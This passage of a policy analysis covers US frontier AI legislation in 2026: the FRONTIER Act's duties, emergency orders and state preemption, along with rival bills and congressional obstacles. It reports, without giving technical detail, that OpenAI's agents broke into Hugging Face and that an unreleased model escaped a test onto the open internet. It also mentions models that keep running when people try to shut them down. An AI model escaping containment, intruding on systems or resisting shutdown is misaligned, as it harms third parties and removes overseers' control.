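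The super PACs may not have been the most important use of the money, either. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, and the Brockmans gave $50 million, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. If those totals include their gifts to Leading the Future, more than half of the money went elsewhere. Musk, one of the people who phoned Trump in May, outspent both AI networks several times over. Large donors don't need an AI super PAC to get a president's attention. This doesn't prove that donations caused Trump to listen in May, but it means the industry could have had influence even though its super PACs did poorly.

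The effect of voter pressure is clearer, but the evidence concerns data centers rather than AI security. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew, he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for new data centers, but he still lost to Gina Hinojosa. Several other Republicans made similar reversals, as one would expect if voters were driving policy.

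Nothing comparable happened on frontier security at the federal level. Trump signed the voluntary Accord five weeks before the vote, so he may have been partly trying to reassure the public. Yet he showed little sign of fearing a voter backlash over AI. Before the election he said that people who wanted to live in "squalor" should not have a data center, and he continued to oppose federal regulation.

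Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, predicted after the election that members of Congress would be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI spending, according to a syndicated article that NDTV Profit republished. He is probably right about data centers, because a member who sides with the industry can expect an opponent to run ads about it. Congress has not yet voted on incident reports or the security of model weights, so no member has lost a seat over a vote on either issue.

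## The FRONTIER Act and why Congress has passed no frontier AI law

The most serious bipartisan attempt to make Congress vote on frontier AI law is H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in artificial intelligence, wrote it with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill would write into federal law most of what California, New York and Illinois require of frontier developers, and would let the commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model. By 1 December 2026, neither chamber had passed it, and Obernolte had not accepted Trahan's latest changes.

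### From the June draft to the July bill

Obernolte and Trahan began with a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which they released on 4 June, two days after Trump signed his order on frontier models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the largest developers would publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors, and the testing center CAISI would get a statutory basis and $300 million over three years. In return, states could not regulate how companies build models, though they could still regulate how people use them.

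*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance and another technology trade group supported the draft, but unions and consumer groups objected to its limits on states. The leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that it would turn the existing floor of state laws into "a federal ceiling". His group was already running ads in Massachusetts aimed at Trahan. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze, Broadband Breakfast reported.

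The sponsors then introduced the frontier safety rules as a separate bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the bill, called the attack the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The attack can't have prompted the requirement to report incidents, because the June draft already included it. The new bill shortened the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, but New York and Illinois had already chosen 72 hours.

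| | June draft | July bill | Trahan's November outline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | No change reported |
| Outside checks | Every six months | Yearly audit; for the largest developers, also an assessment at least every six months | Adds audits of AI systems that help build new models |
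| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | More kinds of incident |
| Effect on state law | Bars laws on how companies build models | Bars duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | Displaces only weaker laws |
| Expiry | After three years | None | Not reported |

### Who the bill covers and what it requires

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to any company that has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. It adds duties for companies that earned and spent more over the previous three years.

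| Developer | Revenue and AI spending | Duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier | Over $50 million and at least $1 billion | Also register, follow a published risk framework, hire a yearly auditor, and report on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier | Over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed organization to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

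The spending test would cover some developers that the states' $500 million revenue test does not, because a company can train powerful models before it earns much from them. But a company that spent $5 billion on a model and sold nothing would still not need a risk framework.

Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The bill requires them to consider more efficient training methods, but those methods may allow a developer to train a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations. Congress would have to pass another law to cover such a model.

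A company's risk framework would cover much the same subjects as under California's SB 53, but it would also have to meet a federal standard, so a company could not comply just by following a weak framework of its own. A new under secretary for AI security at the Commerce Department would write the standard within 180 days. The commerce secretary would appoint this official, so a secretary who disliked regulation could choose someone who would set a very low standard.

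An auditor would check each year whether a company had followed its own framework, as in Illinois. The licensed organizations would judge whether the safeguards are good enough, based on whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of both. The bill lets these organizations and the officials who license them decide how to make that comparison. A very profitable model could therefore pass despite a real chance of causing mass deaths, depending on how they valued lives and economic gains.

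A company might not have to change anything after a bad assessment. It would have 14 days to describe what it had done, or planned to do, about the recommended corrections, and the assessor would then give an opinion on whether that was enough. The bill sets penalties for failing to respond but no clear penalty for doing too little, although Commerce's later rules could require corrections. The licensed organizations would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone proved willful misconduct, so their main reason to be careful would be the risk of losing their license.

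Incident reporting is the strongest of the ordinary duties. Developers would have to report stolen weights even if nobody had been hurt, which SB 53 doesn't require. They would also have to report "loss of control" of a model. The bill doesn't define the term, but the Hugging Face attack would probably qualify. On a strict reading, OpenAI would have had to report to the government in late May, when one of its teams noticed that models had reached the open internet during tests. Each day of delay would count as a separate violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million.

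### The emergency order

Section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill's definition covers more than disasters that are about to happen. It includes any "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk need only be a "foreseeable and material risk" of the kind of disaster SB 53 covers, such as one that kills more than 50 people.

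Read literally, this wording requires the risk to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A secretary could use that reading against any model that offers significant help with a biological weapon, but a judge might decide that "imminent" requires more than that.

The process has several steps:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too close, the order can come first.
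2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show adequate evidence for the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the secretary must issue a final order with written reasons, which lasts 90 days and needs a new finding for each renewal.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington.

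Defying an order would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and willful defiance could mean ten years in prison. No court could review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional claims. A company could therefore lose its main product for 45 days before a judge looked at the government's reasons. By comparison, Commerce's June 2026 letter took Fable 5 off the market for about 18 days.

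Even so, Anthropic would have had more protection under section 8 than it had in June. The secretary would have had to state the basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it, and to tell Congress within three days. Section 8 would also be the only legal way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But officials could avoid section 8 by giving a different reason. In June they relied on export law, citing a fear that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, and they could argue that section 8 doesn't cover that risk.

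### State laws under section 9(b)

Section 9(b), a single sentence, divided the bill's supporters. Under it, no state could "adopt or enforce" a law that puts "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, or incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate people who use AI, set rules for their own AI purchases, and apply general laws to developers.

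"New" could mean obligations that states create after the act passes, or any obligation that the act doesn't contain. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause targets, so the clause is evidently meant to cover existing laws.

This preemption is narrower than the June draft's. The draft would have displaced a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, but the July bill probably would not. Section 9(b) has two less obvious problems. It has no delayed effective date, so states would have to stop enforcing their preempted laws as soon as the act passed, while large developers would have a year to publish a federal framework. It would also bar states from requiring developers to report safety incidents involving any AI model, although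 the federal reporting duty covers only frontier models.

Suppose Illinois changed its law to require two audits a year instead of one, and told auditors to judge whether a developer's safeguards were adequate as well as whether it had followed its framework. A developer that earned $1 billion in each of the last three years and spent $4 billion on AI over the same period would be below the federal bill's highest threshold, so federal law would require one audit a year, limited to whether the developer had followed its framework.

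Under the July text, Illinois could not enforce its rule, and the developer would need only the federal audit. Trahan's November outline would preempt weaker state laws but let "more protective" ones stand, an approach called floor preemption. The Illinois rule would remain in force because it requires more audits and more thorough ones. The developer might be able to use the same auditor for both governments, but it would have to meet the Illinois standard.

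| State rule | July text | November outline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The stricter Illinois audit described above | Illinois could not enforce it | Survives |
| California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents | California could not enforce it | Gives way to the 72-hour federal deadline |
| The child protection plans in Utah's failed frontier bill | Allowed, as a protection for minors | Allowed, if Trahan keeps that exception |

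Other cases would be harder to decide. Suppose Illinois required two audits a year but kept its easier test of whether a company follows its own framework. The very largest developers would then face more frequent compliance audits under state law, but only federal law would require an assessment of whether their safeguards worked. Whether the state rule is stricter would depend on whether one compares only the compliance audits or everything each government requires. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide that a state law is more protective. Trahan had not released a full text by 29 November, so that question remained unanswered.

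She published the outline 16 days after Democrats won both chambers. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she might advance the new version without Obernolte. She had needed a Republican partner while Republicans controlled the House, and would be freer to change the terms under a Democratic majority. The new version would also require developers to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to create the next models with little human work.

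### The rival bills

Other members of Congress have proposed testing models, shutting them down, making their developers pay for damage, or stopping the most advanced work.

| Approach | Main proposals | What they would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act; the 2025 bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal | Have NIST test and verify models; make developers of advanced models take part in an Energy Department evaluation program |
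| Shutdown | AI Kill Switch Act, by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | Let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown |
| Liability | AI Agent Accountability Act, by Hawley and Chris Murphy; Trahan's CLAIM Act | Let victims sue when AI agents hack them |
| Ban or pause | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar | Bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists |
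| Waivers | Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act | Let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules |

Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed licensing in their 2023 framework, and their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025 came fairly close to it. Developers of the most advanced models would have to submit them to an Energy Department program and could not release them without complying. Cruz's bill from the same month would instead let companies apply for two-year waivers from federal rules, which officials could renew for up to ten years in total. This might help a company whose medical AI doesn't fit older rules, but it has little to do with frontier AI security, since there is no federal frontier statute to waive.

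Lieu, a California Democrat, and Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. However, it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). So it would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, in which an unreleased model escaped from a test. The FRONTIER Act does not have this gap, because its emergency orders also apply to development and internal use.

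Liability would not depend on a government testing program or an official willing to act. Hugging Face could have sued OpenAI without showing an intent to attack, which federal hacking law generally requires. The threat of damages would also give developers a reason to watch their tests more closely. But damages come only after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth.

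The Sanders–Casar bill defines superintelligence partly by its abilities, which Crowell & Moring say include speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without authorization, and continuing to run when a person tries to shut it down. If a model had to meet every criterion, the ban might not cover any yet, though the agents that broke into Hugging Face had already met the one about secured systems. The argument about China would also be strongest against a general pause, because Chinese developers could carry on.

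Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the ban, reportedly plans another bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator, has a framework that focuses on prompt incident reporting. That idea has the widest support of these, since it also appears in the FRONTIER Act, the Kill Switch Act and all three state frontier laws.

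### Committees

None of these bills has passed, and many of the difficulties come from how Congress works rather than from public opposition. Hendrix cites a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

A House bill goes to every committee that has authority over part of its subject, and each can delay it. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the June draft would have gone to as many as eight committees. Obernolte and Trahan therefore divided most of it into 11 smaller bills. In July, the House Science Committee approved the ones it had received, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow", hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December on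 a package that recombined the bills.

The FRONTIER Act alone went to two committees, Energy and Commerce as well as Science, and Lieu's bill went to a third, Homeland Security. If both bills passed, the Departments of Commerce and Homeland Security would each have the power to shut down some of the same models.

A single AI committee might settle such conflicts. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland supported a joint committee of both chambers, but Senate Democrats reelected Chuck Schumer as their leader over him on 1 December. Schumer hasn't said whether he wants a joint committee. In the House, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel. Incoming committee leaders then lobbied against the idea to protect their own authority.

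They have an obvious interest in the outcome, but their argument is reasonable, because another panel would not help much if it could only hold hearings. The House already had a 24-member bipartisan AI task force, which Obernolte chaired and Lieu co-chaired. In April 2026 the two introduced a bill that combined more than 20 earlier proposals, and Congress hasn't passed that either.

### Sixty votes and the veto

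A bill with almost unanimous support in the House can still fail in the Senate. On 16 September the House voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would push state regulators to consider making large data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need. Senate Democrats then blocked the bill, which won 57 votes to 43 but needed 60, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

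The Senate can reach the threshold. On 9 November it voted 73 to 25 to advance a different bill, which would change federal permitting and protect electricity customers from the costs of data centers. But both bills were about electricity, and no comparable vote has shown how senators would divide on frontier AI.

No frontier AI bill has reached Trump, so he has not needed to veto one. White House opposition can stop a measure while it is still in Congress, as it helped to do in 2025, when negotiators removed Senator Banks's chip export proposal from the defense bill. A sponsor who expects a veto also has less reason to spend months gathering votes.

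Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. If every Democrat in the new Congress voted to override, they would still need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Overcoming a filibuster takes 60 votes in the Senate, so they would need only four Republican senators. Trump's opposition would therefore be a much bigger obstacle to a frontier safety bill than the filibuster.

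### The trade of safety duties for preemption

The bargain in the FRONTIER Act looked sensible because only Congress could give developers a single set of rules and safety advocates duties that applied in all 50 states. In a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, praised its uniform standards as an alternative to a "fifty-state" patchwork.

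It was hard to find terms that both sides would accept. Under a ceiling on state law, safety advocates lose the three laws they already have and the chance to pass stronger ones, and they have to trust a Commerce Department that has promised to free companies from regulation. A floor removes that objection but also much of what industry hoped to gain, since Illinois could still require more than Congress did. Trahan's change in November made the bill easier for Democrats to support and harder for Obernolte.

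Lieu's position shows how little room there is for agreement. In December 2025 he said federal rules could displace state ones once Congress set a "reasonable standard". By November 2026 he was saying he would reject any bill that treated federal standards as a ceiling, and was drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that would make them a floor. These positions are compatible only if the federal standard is strict enough that states rarely want to exceed it.

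Republicans have also tried offering something other than frontier safety in exchange for preemption. In March 2026, after two failed attempts to attach preemption to unrelated legislation, the White House and House Republican leaders considered adding it to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. This might have attracted members who cared more about children's safety than about catastrophic risk. But it would have overridden state frontier laws without replacing them with federal frontier duties, which was also the main objection to the 2025 moratorium that the Senate removed 99 to 1.

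### Technical staff

Few people in Congress can judge whether a test of a frontier model is meaningful. Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment from the 1970s until it defunded the office in 1995. Members who want technical advice on AI now depend more on companies, advocacy groups and executive agencies, each with its own interest in the answer.

The members who founded the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November designed it partly around this problem. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, the caucus plans to respond quickly by drawing on members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services. Those contacts may be useful, but after an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the people with the best information would work for the company under scrutiny. Staff with their own expertise could at least tell members what to ask.

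The FRONTIER Act deals with the shortage by leaving most technical decisions to Commerce and licensed private organizations. This seems wise, because technology changes faster than Congress amends laws. But Commerce would then face much of the same shortage, and it would have 180 days to set minimum standards, create a licensing system and decide which changes to a model need a new report.

The bill's text also misstates the coverage threshold, an error that technical review ought to catch. It prints the threshold as 10 multiplied by 26, or 260 operations, while Trahan's summary gives 10^26. Read literally, the bill would treat almost any general-purpose AI model as a frontier model. The error probably came from formatting and is easy to fix, so it is weak evidence of a lack of expertise.

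### December 2026 and the next Congress

The caucus has more than two dozen members from both parties. Moran co-chairs it with Democrats George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia. They want to reduce AI's dangers without giving up American leadership, and they plan to help write and advance bills. A caucus can't hold a formal committee vote or send a bill to the floor, so it will mainly be useful for finding Republicans who would support a compromise. Trahan and Beyer had already appealed to House leaders on 16 September, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), but the House still had not passed a frontier AI bill by the end of November.

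Obernolte still hopes to pass his legislation before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. Republicans have good reason to hurry because they will lose control of both chambers. But a deal in December is unlikely, since Democrats expect to write the next version themselves and have just as much reason to wait, even though Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said in September that "we need to get Jay's legislation done".

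Lieu wants his shutdown bill passed before January too, and calls it "a common sense idea". If the bill doesn't address state laws, it avoids the hardest dispute, but it would give a federal department a new power over companies that Trump has said he doesn't want to regulate. The chip provisions have a much better chance of passing than either frontier bill, because they are already in the defense bill and congressional leaders have agreed to them.

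Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by 3 January expires and has to be reintroduced. Democrats in both chambers will then decide which bills get hearings, and Lieu will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats. Democrats could probably get a frontier bill with floor preemption through the House, but in the Senate they would need at least four Republican votes. Hawley's is a plausible one, since he has co-sponsored a testing bill and a liability bill with Democrats.

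Trump's signature would be harder to get. He would be most likely to accept an incident reporting requirement, since the head of his own task force has considered making reporting mandatory and the group's report is due in February. Trump also wants a federal law that limits state AI rules, so he might accept a reporting requirement in exchange for one. Democrats could refuse unless the law only set a minimum that states could exceed, and the negotiators would then face the same dispute that divided Trahan and Obernolte.

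The new committee chairs can investigate without Trump's consent. They can subpoena records about the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's incidents and the unpublished framework for reviewing models before release. Ed Markey, a Democratic senator, joked on election night about how many subpoenas his party would issue. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked Congress for mandatory incident reports, a government power to halt dangerous models, and liability rules. Hearings could give members the evidence to draft all three, including when OpenAI's staff first knew that its models were escaping.

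States may act before Congress does. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and each new state frontier AI law would make a single national standard more valuable to developers. If several states copied Illinois, developers might accept stricter federal duties than those in the July bill in exchange for a ban on stricter state laws. But Democrats would also have more to give up in that deal if strong state laws were already in place.
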